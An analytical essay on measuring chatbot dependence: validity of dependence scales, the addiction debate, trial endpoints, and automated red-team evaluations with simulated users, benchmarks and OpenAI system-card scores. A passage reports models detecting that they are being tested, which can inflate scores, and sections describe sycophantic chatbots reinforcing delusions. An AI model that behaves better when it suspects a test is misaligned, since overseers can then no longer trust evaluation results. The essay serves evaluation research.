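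To measure harm to work, sleep and health, researchers can ask for things users can count, such as hours slept last night, shifts missed this month and medical appointments skipped. Chandra and colleagues instead asked participants in an exit survey how far they agreed with ten statements about negative outcomes, including "My mental health issues were exacerbated by my use of AI". A user can report that their anxiety got worse, but can't know whether it would have got worse anyway. A better method is to ask both groups in a randomised trial how anxious they are at the start and at the end, without asking about the cause, and then compare the groups to find what the chatbot caused.

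Another of the ten statements combined two claims, that the participant relied mainly on AI for company and that this left less time for friends and relatives. A widow who relies mainly on a chatbot for company but sees her son as often as before cannot answer it accurately.

### The questionnaires

Most researchers measure several of these endpoints at once with a scale, a set of items whose scores they add or average. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use published from 2023 to 2025. Five set out to validate a new scale. Others borrowed scales for social media, smartphones and computers, and one took seven items from a scale for addiction to fast food. The table adds the ADS-9, a nine-item affective dependence scale. Psychologists built it for relationships between people, and Fang and colleagues applied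 it to ChatGPT.

| Scale | What it covers | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-9 | Distress when apart, and a feeling of needing the other party | Needing a partner may differ from needing a product |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (2024) | Symptoms modelled on internet gaming disorder | Assumes that chatbot use goes wrong as gaming does |
| Dependence on AI scale (2024) | Vulnerability, performance, image, outside approval, fear of becoming obsolete | A worker anxious about being replaced could score high |
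| AI over-reliance scale (2024) | Reliance on AI for reading, writing and arithmetic | Leaves out emotional dependence |
| LLM Dependence Scale (2025) | Trust in the model's answers; withdrawal, tolerance and impairment | Counts trust as a form of dependence |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale (2025) | Items from earlier technology scales and from in-depth interviews | Borrows its criteria from other technologies |

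Even reviewers disagree about what some of these scales measure. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* says the Dependence on AI scale captures emotional reliance, a description that hardly fits the components Dagnino and colleagues list. At least five later studies used the scale, some to study compulsive use and others to study reliance.

A single questionnaire can also mix emotional dependence with other things. Dagnino and colleagues found one that included "I often use ChatGPT involuntarily", which is about control, "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", which is about affection, and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", which may only mean that ChatGPT is useful. Because the answers are added together, a contented user and a distressed one could get the same total score.

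The usual statistical checks would not expose this problem. Researchers commonly report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the answers to a scale's items go together. If a scale has k items and the average correlation between them is r, then in its standardised form

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A scale that mixes items about affection, usefulness and control can look reliable because heavy users may agree with all three kinds. Nine items with an average correlation of 0.4 have a standardized Cronbach's alpha of 3.6 / 4.2, or about 0.86, well above the 0.7 that researchers commonly accept.

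Factor analysis tests whether a scale's items fall into the groups that its designers intended. Cheng and colleagues (2026) used it on answers from 375 people to check a new scale of attachment to AI. People who worry about being abandoned scored higher on the scale, and people who avoid closeness scored lower. These results support the scale as a measure of attachment, but they don't show at what score attachment starts to damage someone's life.

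To learn what the scores mean, researchers would have to compare them with clinical interviews or with what happens to users later. Dagnino and colleagues report neither check for any of the five new scales. Almost all of the 37 studies in their review were surveys, most collected data only once, and 20 used college or university students. Interviewers would also have no agreed diagnosis to apply. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews the psychiatric evidence and does not treat problematic chatbot use as an established disorder.

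Unvalidated cut-offs can make dependence look very common. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) reports a finding that more than 76% of regular users had mild to moderate problematic use. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment. These figures measure different things, but a company and its critics could each cite the one that suited them.

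Even a good scale would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 1% of users are dependent and that a scale flags 90% of them along with 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 90 of the 100 who are dependent and 990 of the 9,900 who are not. Only one flagged user in twelve would be dependent. A study that screened people with the scale could correct for this by having clinicians interview those flagged, plus a random sample of the rest to find cases the scale missed.

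Another weakness of the ADS-9 in a general population is that most people score near the bottom. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the average was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) of 0.73. If a chatbot raised the scores of 2% of users by three points and didn't affect the rest, the average would rise by only 0.06. It would rise just as much if every user's score went up by 0.06, a change too small to matter. The researchers also measured the baseline after participants had used the chatbot for a week, so it included any dependence that had already developed.

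### Is it an addiction?

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, object to the idea of ChatGPT addiction. They count at least four scales for it, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and argue that such scales can label heavy or habitual use as an illness. They note that new technologies have often caused moral panics, and warn that a panic over chatbots could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation. They would call a behaviour addictive only if there were convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and they judged that research on chatbots had not provided it.

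A more recent critical review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* reached a similar conclusion. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, reports that the reviewers examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. They accepted that these bonds can be personally meaningful, but concluded that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They instead placed people's involvement on a wide spectrum. Many chatbot studies count people as attached if they agree with the statement "I feel attached". In attachment theory, the psychology of close bonds, attachment also involves behaviour such as seeking the other party out in distress and protesting at separation.

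On the other side, Shen and colleagues believe that chatbot addiction exists and comes in distinct types. They searched 14 Reddit forums and analysed 334 entries in which users described their own addictive use. Where they could assign a type, they found three:

- **Escapist roleplay** (125 entries), in which people lose themselves in fictional worlds and characters.
- **Pseudosocial companionship** (86), in which people form strong emotional bonds with a chatbot as a friend, relative or partner.
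- **Epistemic rabbit holes** (13), in which people pursue one question after another.

Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. Salience appeared in 55% of those, conflict with other activities in 32%, relapse in 23% and withdrawal in 19%. Difficulty managing emotions was about twice as common in companionship cases as in roleplay cases (36% against 17%).

These accounts answer part of the objection, because some of the writers describe schoolwork suffering and repeated failures to quit. They can't show how common such cases are, because Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession" and kept only entries whose writers reported the problem in themselves. Nearly everyone in the sample therefore already thought they had it. The researchers also used Griffiths's components to guide the coding of symptoms, so it is less surprising that the symptoms matched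 his list. The coders agreed well (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but agreement about what a post describes does not confirm that the writer is ill.

Psychiatrists are also divided. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026), a viewpoint article based on emerging clinical observations, argues that a behavioural addiction framework could help explain how intensive use interacts with vulnerability to psychosis. The wider evidence is limited. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) appraised 22 empirical reports on engagement with conversational AI and dependence, and rated 16 as lower-weight evidence and six as moderate.

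Part of the disagreement is about which mistake is worse. Treating ordinary attachment as illness could shame people who have found some comfort and push companies to make chatbots needlessly cold. Shen and colleagues reply that leaving real problems undiagnosed harms people too. Both sides could accept impairment as the test. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues require it, and the posts that best support Shen and colleagues' case describe impairment. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* (2026) also describes an approach that defines problematic use by its consequences, without calling it a clinical disorder.

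A measure of chatbot dependence has to test explicitly for harm. The DSM-5, the manual American psychiatrists use, lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder and requires at least five within 12 months. A questionnaire that copied the list and only counted the criteria met could flag someone for preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, escapism and hiding their use, even if they had lost nothing by it. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder is closer to what a chatbot trial needs, because it centres on impaired control, growing priority over other activities, and continuing despite negative consequences.

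Impairment alone would be too broad a measure, because a student who loses sleep over an essay may use a chatbot throughout without being dependent on it. It can also miss people who have few obligations to neglect. A retired man who lives alone may neglect none, yet spend every evening trying and failing to stop using a chatbot. For him, severe distress should count as harm. A company can estimate how many people lose control of their use and suffer for it, whether or not psychiatrists call the condition an addiction.

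### Equal hours, opposite outcomes

Minutes of use are a convenient endpoint because companies already record them, but they don't distinguish use that helps someone from use that is hard to stop. Two hypothetical users, Ines and Colin, each spend an hour a day with the same chatbot. Ines, 67, is recovering from a hip operation and talks to it after lunch. It encourages her to ring old colleagues, and by the third month she is meeting two of them every week. Colin, 34, drives a delivery van and spends his hour in about twenty short checks between drops. He has tried to leave his phone in the glovebox on ten working days and managed it on two.

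| After three months | Ines | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 60 | 60 |
| Enjoyment, 0 to 100 | 78 | 52 |
| Failed attempts to cut down | 0 of 0 | 8 of 10 |
| Hours with friends each week, before and after | 1, then 5 | 6, then 1 |
| Work or health | Walks further each week | Formal warning for late deliveries |

Ines and Colin both use the chatbot for 60 minutes a day, so counting minutes doesn't distinguish them. If the company changes the chatbot so that Ines uses it for only 30 minutes and Colin still uses it for 60, their average falls by a quarter. The company could announce a success, although Colin is no better off and Ines may have lost something she valued.

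Time spent with a chatbot is not enough to show whether a person depends on it. Fang and colleagues cite a finding that people deeply involved in online games had better psychosocial outcomes than lonely people who played casually. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) notes that people who use chatbots for similar amounts of time can do so for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance or as a central part of managing their emotions. Minutes are still worth recording as a measure of exposure. A sudden rise in use, or a shift into a person's normal sleeping hours, is a good reason to ask that person more questions.

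### A small set of endpoints

A trial could keep benefit, attachment and impairment apart with three short groups of measures.

| Group | What to measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Loneliness and mood | Before first use, at weeks 4 and 12, and a month after the trial ends |
| Attachment | Liking and the wish to return, scored separately; distress during one announced pause | Ratings weekly; the pause in week 10; unprompted use in the month after the trial |
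| Impairment | Failed attempts to cut down; lost sleep, missed work, reduced human contact, worse health or severe distress | Before first use, then monthly for a year |

The main endpoint would be the share of people who show both impaired control and resulting harm at two monthly checks in a row. Requiring two checks would exclude someone who had one bad fortnight. A share can also be used directly in the formula for dependence liability. In the invented example, Colin would count if his difficulties lasted from one check to the next. Ines would not count, even if she became very fond of the chatbot.

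Attachment would remain a secondary endpoint. If it rose while loneliness fell and impairment stayed level, participants would like a product that does them some good. If attachment and impairment rose together, the weekly ratings would help show which came first. A combined score should not let benefit offset impairment, because some people may benefit while others are harmed.

The questions about control also need a baseline, because many adults already use chatbots and some participants will have tried to cut down before the trial begins. Those who have never tried would provide no information about control without the planned pause, which asks them to stop temporarily. A participant who refuses the pause because they see no reason to stop has not lost control, but one who agrees to it, wants to keep to it and breaks it within hours may have. Clinicians who do not know which chatbot each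 person used could then interview everyone who meets the definition and a sample of those who do not.

The year of follow-up matters because both sets of gaming criteria typically require a pattern lasting 12 months. A four-week trial can detect early loss of control or a fall in human contact, but it can't distinguish a lasting problem from an intense first month of use.

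## Testing the model without human users

Chatbots change so often that a trial with a year of follow-up could produce results for a version nobody uses any more. Companies therefore also test the model on its own. A program sends it messages, and a grader checks the replies for behaviour that might encourage dependence, such as telling a user that it understands them better than their friends do. Because no human takes part, these tests are cheap and put nobody at risk, but they can't measure lost sleep, failed attempts to stop or any other effect on a person.

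### Three ways to set up a test

The simplest test sends the model an invented message, such as "You're the only one who gets me," as the opening of a conversation and grades the single reply. Every model receives the same words, so a tester can compare many models fairly, but few people would open a conversation with a chatbot that way.

A fixed long dialogue places the message at the end of an existing transcript. The model reads the whole transcript, including replies it did not write, and writes only the next reply. OpenAI typically uses very long conversations in which its past models behaved badly. In the example, an older model might have spent forty messages calling itself the user's best friend. The new model has to break that pattern, which is harder than answering well from a clean start because language models tend to continue in the style of the text before them. The test ends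 after that one reply, so it can't measure how a good reply would change what the user says next.

In the third kind of test, a second language model, called the simulated user, plays the human in a live conversation. Its instructions might describe a lonely student who hates being told to see friends. If the tested model suggests ringing a sister, the student might answer that the sister never listens, and the tester learns whether the model holds its position or gives way. OpenAI introduced such tests shortly before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI's simulated users are adversarial, so this is a red-team test, in which people or programs try to draw bad behaviour out of a model before release.

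| | Fixed prompt | Fixed long dialogue | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One message | A transcript that ends with a user's message | Instructions for the simulated user |
| Grader | Usually a language model with a list of traits or rules | A language model applying the company's policy | An automated check against the company's policy |
| Score | Share of replies that show each trait or break a rule | Share of final replies that comply | Share of all the model's replies that comply |
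| What counts as failure | A reply that encourages attachment or breaks a rule | A final reply that breaks the policy | Any reply that breaks the policy, at any point |

### OpenAI's first scores for emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the first results of the company's emotional reliance test, in which a language model checks replies in fixed conversations against company policy. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507, meaning about half its replies complied, and the version released on 3 October scored 0.976. OpenAI's announcement gave these results as 50% and 97%, alongside a clinician review and an estimate from live traffic.

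| What OpenAI examined | Who or what judged it | Older model | Result for the October model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | Automated grader | GPT-5, August 2025 | 97% compliant, against 50% |
| 507 replies in difficult conversations | Clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired answers |
| Recent live traffic | OpenAI's own estimate | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short |

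All three comparisons favour the October model, but by very different amounts. According to the automated grader, failing replies fell by about 95%, from 49.3% to 2.4%. The clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers, but they used a different baseline, GPT-4o, so the two results are not directly comparable. If the October model failed only 2.4% of the time by the clinicians' standard too, GPT-4o would have failed only about 4.1% of the time (0.58 × 4.1 ≈ 2.4). That would be surprisingly low for conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. The clinicians probably either applied a stricter standard than the grader or judged harder conversations.

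OpenAI built the automated test around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the failure rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A test like this can detect progress on known problems, but it may miss new weaknesses in a new model. Suppose an old model often claimed to feel lonely when the user was away, and its successor never does this but ends each evening by promising to finish a story tomorrow. The successor could get a nearly perfect score on a test built from the old model's failures.

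OpenAI uses its written guides to good and bad replies, which it calls taxonomies, both to train the model and to track its performance. If a guide leaves out a habit of the model's that draws people back, training won't discourage that habit and the test won't penalise it.

OpenAI published an example of how it wants its model to reply when a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model says that it is there to add to what people give, not replace it, and that the user deserves connection with others. It also offers to be there "anytime you want to think out loud" and ends by asking what makes these conversations easier. The reply explicitly encourages human contact, but the offer of constant availability and the closing question could also keep the user talking to the model. Checking the reply for policy violations can't show which effect is stronger.

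### Scores for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* also reported results from simulated users, giving emotional reliance scores for seven models. Scores rose from 0.857 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.953 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.985 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, then fell to 0.915 for GPT-5.5 before returning to 0.953 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, the share of failing replies rose from 1.5% to 8.5%. An automated test can easily detect such a drop in score, while detecting it with a human trial would be slow and costly.

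OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update, compares the new versions of GPT-5.6 with earlier ChatGPT models. It includes a separate emotional reliance test for users under 18, which uses difficult examples derived from real traffic. That test applies a stricter policy under which the model must not, for example, engage in romantic roleplay with a teenager or present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships.

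| Model (higher scores are better) | Emotional reliance, simulated user | Emotional reliance, under-18 policy | Self-harm, simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.965 | 0.927 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant after its June update | 0.989 | 0.937 | 0.967 |
| August version of GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.961 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| August version of GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.965 | 0.927 | 0.911 |

OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol as largely comparable with the June model on the simulated-user tests, except for a statistically significant decline on self-harm. But on emotional reliance, the share of failing replies rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. If OpenAI used an ordinary test at the 5% level, a difference of that size would be significant with only about 240 independent replies from each model. The test therefore seems to provide less information than 240 independent replies would, perhaps because replies in the same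 conversation resemble one another. A test that small can't rule out a real tripling of failures. By the FDA's standard for abuse potential, a non-significant difference would not be enough to show that the models are comparable.

The score is also calculated per reply, whereas users experience whole conversations. If failures were spread at random, 55% of 20-reply conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol would contain at least one failure (1 − 0.961²⁰), compared with 20% for the June model. Failures probably cluster, so the true percentages are likely lower, but the affected conversations would then contain several failures each. A company could report the failure rates per reply and per conversation from the same transcripts.

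Test results also vary with a model's settings. On the fixed-conversation test, OpenAI reported 0.945 for GPT-5.1 Instant but 0.785 for GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons for longer before it answers. For the August card, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most use happens there. The model may behave differently at higher settings.

In September, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated-user test of emotional reliance, according to OpenAI. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did not differ significantly from the GPT-5.6 models they replaced. All three GPT-6 models scored higher than their GPT-5.6 counterparts on emotional reliance under the under-18 policy. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has since listed an October update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, so their September scores are for older versions.

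### When simulation and live use disagree

OpenAI tests self-harm and emotional reliance in the same way, so the August card's self-harm results are a useful check on the method. With simulated users, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies on self-harm that failed rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. But in online experiments before launch, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would investigate the difference.

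The simulated users may have been unrealistic, or so extreme that they exposed a weakness real users rarely trigger. Safeguards could also account for some of the gap, because OpenAI runs its content tests on the model alone, while ChatGPT has further protections.

The online experiments may also have been too small. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, so an experiment with 100,000 messages would include about 50 such messages. If the old model mishandled 2% of these and the new one 6%, the expected number of bad replies would rise from one to three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI has enough traffic to run much larger experiments, but the card gives no sample size with the finding.

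These explanations would call for different responses. If the simulated users were unrealistic, OpenAI should improve them. If the online experiment was too small, the simulation may have given the only warning. Even a large online experiment of this kind would only count bad replies, and more users could become dependent on a model without that count rising.

### Independent benchmarks

*INTIMA* (2025) is a benchmark, a standard set of test items that anyone can use to compare models. It has 368 prompts covering four broad categories of user behaviour. The prompts are based on Reddit posts about people's experiences with AI and on psychological theories of attachment, one-sided relationships with media figures, and the habit of treating machines as human. An automated grader checks each of the model's replies for traits that reinforce companionship and traits that reinforce boundaries.

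*INTIMA* gives more detail than a single compliance score. A model that answered every message about loneliness with only a list of helplines might never break OpenAI's policy, but it would show little companionship on *INTIMA*. A reply can also be warm and recommend human company, as OpenAI's example does. *INTIMA* does not establish how much of each is good for a person.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) builds its test cases from real user messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and language models. The researchers filtered the conversations, had several models label them, and rewrote some in a controlled way to test whether a model violates a set of rules they call the Social AI Design Code. Starting from real messages means testers don't have to guess how a lonely person writes. But WildChat may not reflect how people use newer models, and the benchmark covers only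 the kinds of use recorded there.

Some of the code's requirements also concern the product rather than the reply, such as those on notifications and time limits, and *EUDAIMONIA* can't test them. This is a serious gap in measuring dependence, because two apps that run the same model could get the same score even if one of them messages its users every night to say it misses them.

*EUDAIMONIA* also continued 90 of the conversations for three more exchanges with a simulated user. A model that broke a rule in its opening reply was more likely to break one later. Testing a single reply therefore gives some information about later ones, at least over the next few exchanges. This result is also the reason to expect failures in OpenAI's tests to cluster.

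### Whether automated graders agree with clinicians

A language model can grade thousands of replies in the time a psychiatrist would need for a few dozen. But automated graders have known biases, including a tendency to favor long or confident answers regardless of content. Researchers therefore need to check a grader's ratings of emotional reliance against clinicians' ratings.

The agreement figure that OpenAI published in October 2025 does not provide that check, because it measures how often clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time across mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, which OpenAI calls fair.

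How good that agreement is depends on how many replies the clinicians rejected, because two people can agree by chance. If each clinician rejected half the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each rejected only a fifth, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between about 0.09 and 0.28, which is poor. Either way, the clinicians disagreed about roughly one reply in four. A difference of two or three percentage points between two models is small compared with that disagreement, though a consistent grader can still detect it.

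The most direct check would be to have clinicians and the grader score the same replies independently. Overall agreement would be misleading because most replies are acceptable. Suppose most clinicians reject 100 of 1,000 replies, and the grader rejects 60 of those and no others. They would agree on 96% of replies, but the grader would miss 40% of the bad ones, and the model would score 94% instead of 90%. A company should report the share of rejected replies that the grader misses, with a separate figure for emotional reliance.

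### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

OpenAI describes its simulated users as realistic yet adversarial, but these two aims conflict. An adversarial user pushes the model until it breaks a policy, which many people who come to depend on a chatbot may never do. For example, a man who chats pleasantly for three hours every night, and is grateful when the model suggests calling a friend, gives it few opportunities to break a policy.

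One way to test realism is to show a judge a real conversation and a simulated one and ask which is real. OpenAI ran a similar test for coding, in which GPT-5.6 Sol compared real coding sessions with sessions that used simulated software tools. It picked the simulated session 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The same method would work for simulated users, preferably with human judges as well. However, a simulated user could write convincing messages and still react to kindness or rejection in ways that a lonely person would not.

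Models can also detect that they are being tested. In simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of this in the written reasoning of 8.83% of GPT-6 Astra's sessions, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic, which came from several models. If a model also detects tests in emotional conversations, it may respond more carefully to a simulated user than to a real one, which would make its score too high.

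Replaying real conversations avoids part of the problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that the company now uses alongside its other tests. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, removes the final reply, and has the new model write another. A grader then labels the new replies, and OpenAI uses the share of bad ones to predict the rate after release. In the July card, OpenAI forecast that disallowed replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

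OpenAI can test these forecasts after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of GPT-5.4, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for categories of bad behaviour whose rates in live use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays also contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

This is good evidence that a test without users can predict how a model will behave with them. The human messages are real, but they were written in reply to the old model. Because the new model writes only one reply, the method can't show whether a user would have closed the app or stayed for another hour.

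### A laboratory screen for chatbots

A benchmark score describes the replies a chatbot produces, and researchers then have to argue that such replies lead to dependence. Receptor-binding tests of a drug have a similar limit, since they show where the drug may act but not whether people will want to take it again. Human abuse potential studies measure how people respond to the drug.

A simulated user's return to a chatbot is less informative than a laboratory rat's return to a drug. The rat presses a bar for another dose because the drug has affected it, but the simulated user has no loneliness for a chatbot to relieve and returns the next evening only if a program starts another conversation. Kirk and colleagues could measure changes in loneliness, depression and social connection only because real people talked to their models for a month.

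Some results are worth acting on even without human evidence. If a model tells a simulated teenager to stop confiding in her mother, the company should fix the model even if nobody has shown that such advice causes dependence. A company can conclude much less from a good score, because a chatbot that passes every known test may still create dependence in a way that nobody has thought to test for, just as a drug may be addictive even if it binds to none of the sites linked with abuse.

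To learn whether the scores predict dependence, researchers would have to compare them with how dependent people actually become. *EUDAIMONIA* itself calls for studies that follow real users over time to observe attachment and dependence. Researchers could start by running the steered models from Kirk and colleagues' trial through each benchmark, since the trial has already measured how attached people became to them. Those models could also serve as positive controls, because a good score would mean little on a benchmark that couldn't distinguish the coldest version from the warmest. Attachment in the trial peaked with moderately warm models, so a benchmark that treated every increase in warmth as worse would rank the models incorrectly.

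A fuller study would need many different models. For drugs, the correlation between liking in the laboratory and later reports of abuse was 0.52. If researchers found the same correlation between benchmark scores and dependence across ten chatbots, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.87, so the benchmark might have no predictive value. With thirty chatbots, the interval would narrow to about 0.20 to 0.74. Each chatbot would need its own group of users, large enough to estimate a rate of dependence that may be well below 1%.

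## Why red-team tests miss harms that build slowly

Red-team testers judge a chatbot by its replies, usually within a single conversation. Dependence is a slow-onset harm, meaning it appears only after repeated use over weeks or longer, so a chatbot can pass the test and still make people dependent. The harm is a change in the user, which may not show in any single reply, and it may affect only a vulnerable minority. The chatbot and its users also keep changing after the test ends.

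### The harm is a change in the user

Suppose Daniel, a recently divorced teacher, talks to a chatbot for ten minutes each evening in March. Every reply is kind, and several suggest that he phone his brother. By June he talks to it for three hours a night, sleeps five hours and no longer phones anyone. A grader could read every reply and find nothing to object to.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) argues that a single message only partly shows whether someone's use is compulsive or exclusive, so tests that score single replies largely miss these risks. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues list compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the harms that can develop even when a chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. They argue that even a full transcript isn't enough, because two people can write similar things in very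 different states of mind, and the patients who most worry psychiatrists are sometimes those who say least.

Transcripts without dates also don't show how much time has passed. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions signs of mental health trouble ten times. The user may be curious if all ten mentions come in one conversation, but the same mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may indicate a more serious pattern, even though the amount of text is much the same.

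Some changes show up in what users write, such as a mention of cancelling on friends again, but a simulated user has no real social life to be affected.

### The harm takes accumulated exposure

Each conversation may shift a person only slightly, but the next one starts where the last one ended. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated this process with a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to tell users what they want to hear. The simulated user was perfectly rational, began undecided on a question, and revised their belief over 100 rounds of conversation, with each side's messages influencing the other's. Across 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of sycophancy, more users became convinced of something false as sycophancy increased. The user was a mathematical model, so the simulation shows that small effects can compound, but not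 how often they do in people.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for a similar build-up in about 390,000 real messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this push fades by a factor of e^(−λ) with every turn. If a new push of equal strength arrives every turn, the total levels off at

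1 / (1 − e^(−λ))

times the strength of a single push. For the chatbot's influence on its own later messages, they estimated λ at 0.27, which gives a total of about 4.2. For its influence on the user, λ was 0.86 and the total is about 1.7. A test that ends after one reply can measure none of this accumulation.

Users had a stronger immediate influence on the chatbot than it had on them, but the chatbot's influence lasted longer and exceeded theirs after about two turns. These patterns in the order of messages don't prove cause, because something outside the conversation, such as a sleepless week, could affect the results. Both influences also fade within a few turns, so the model describes build-up during a long conversation better than build-up over months. Delusion is also a different harm from dependence, though both can grow through repeated exchanges.

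### How much a thousand clean tests can rule out

Running more tests seems an obvious remedy. Suppose that each test conversation has the same probability p of failure and that the tests are independent. The probability that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no failures in n independent conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. After 1,000 clean conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. For scale, OpenAI estimated that half that share of weekly users, 0.15%, showed heightened emotional attachment. Lowering the bound to 0.15% would take 2,000 clean conversations, and 0.01% would take 30,000. These bounds hold only if the tests are independent, and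 a thousand variations on ten scripts provide much less information than a thousand unrelated conversations.

An automated tester could run 30,000 conversations, but the bound covers only failures that can occur during a test. Suppose chatbot A never makes anyone dependent, while chatbot B has no effect for six weeks and then makes 2% of its users dependent by the end of week 12. The two behave identically in their first session with a user.

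| Test | Cases expected with A | Cases expected with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-session tests | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 one-session tests | 0 | 0 |
| 200 people followed for 4 weeks | 0 | 0 |
| 200 people followed for 12 weeks | 0 | 4 |

Both chatbots are certain to pass the one-session tests, so passing doesn't help tell them apart. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that a chatbot was like B should still think so after it passes a million of these tests. By contrast, following 200 users of B for 12 weeks would give a 98% chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰).

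The example assumes that the two chatbots behave identically in the first session. If B claimed from the first day to miss its users, a one-session test could detect that. Red-team tests can therefore provide evidence about later dependence only if the chatbots that cause it behave differently from others early on.

### Only a vulnerable minority may be at risk

Suppose 2% of users are especially prone to dependence. If a company draws 1,000 test conversations at random from ordinary use, only about 20 will come from this group. Even if none of the 1,000 shows a failure, the failure rate in the group could be as high as 14%, while the upper bound for all users is only 0.3%.

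In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built one group of simulated users from the Reddit posts of people who often wrote about experiences such as paranoia or hearing voices, and a second group from the posts of people who did not discuss mental health. Each simulated user talked to a model for 34 turns. Delusion-related language increased during the first group's conversations but stayed level or fell in the second group's. In an average over the general public, the second group's results would hide the first group's increase. That increase may partly reflect the simulation, because a language model wrote each user's lines after reading five of that person's posts, and models tend to continue a theme.

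Testers can deliberately include more vulnerable users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) presents SIM-VAIL, an automated red-team test that combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities, including insecure attachment, with six things a user might want from a chatbot, including dependence. The 30 scenarios run for up to ten turns each. Risk grew over those turns in ways that a filter checking one reply at a time would largely miss.

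Testers can simulate only the vulnerabilities they know about. If new parents working night shifts turned out to be at high risk, a test built from psychiatric diagnoses would probably not include them. Morrin and colleagues recommend also testing users who have no apparent vulnerability at the start.

### The product and its users change after the test

Most testers reach a model through its API, a connection that lets programs send it messages. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether results obtained this way apply to the product people use. They ran 20-turn conversations with a simulated user through the API, then ran others on ChatGPT's website, where research assistants pasted in each message by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website. With GPT-5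 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so testers could not correct API results by a fixed amount.

The behaviour of the same GPT-5 endpoint (the model's API address) also changed over time. In mid-August 2025 it produced about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By early October that ratio had roughly reversed, though the endpoint's name was the same. The comparison used only 14 scenarios, but a change that large would make the August result useless as a guide to October. This change was an improvement, but a later update could just as easily make the behaviour worse.

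Memory can change how a chatbot behaves even when the model stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, which carry nothing over from earlier conversations, so they could not test their suspicion that memory helps to reinforce delusions. Even a test with memory switched on would normally start with no stored memories. After six months, Daniel's chatbot would have a record of his divorce, his quarrels with his brother and the phrases that comfort him, and no tester would have tried the chatbot with that record.

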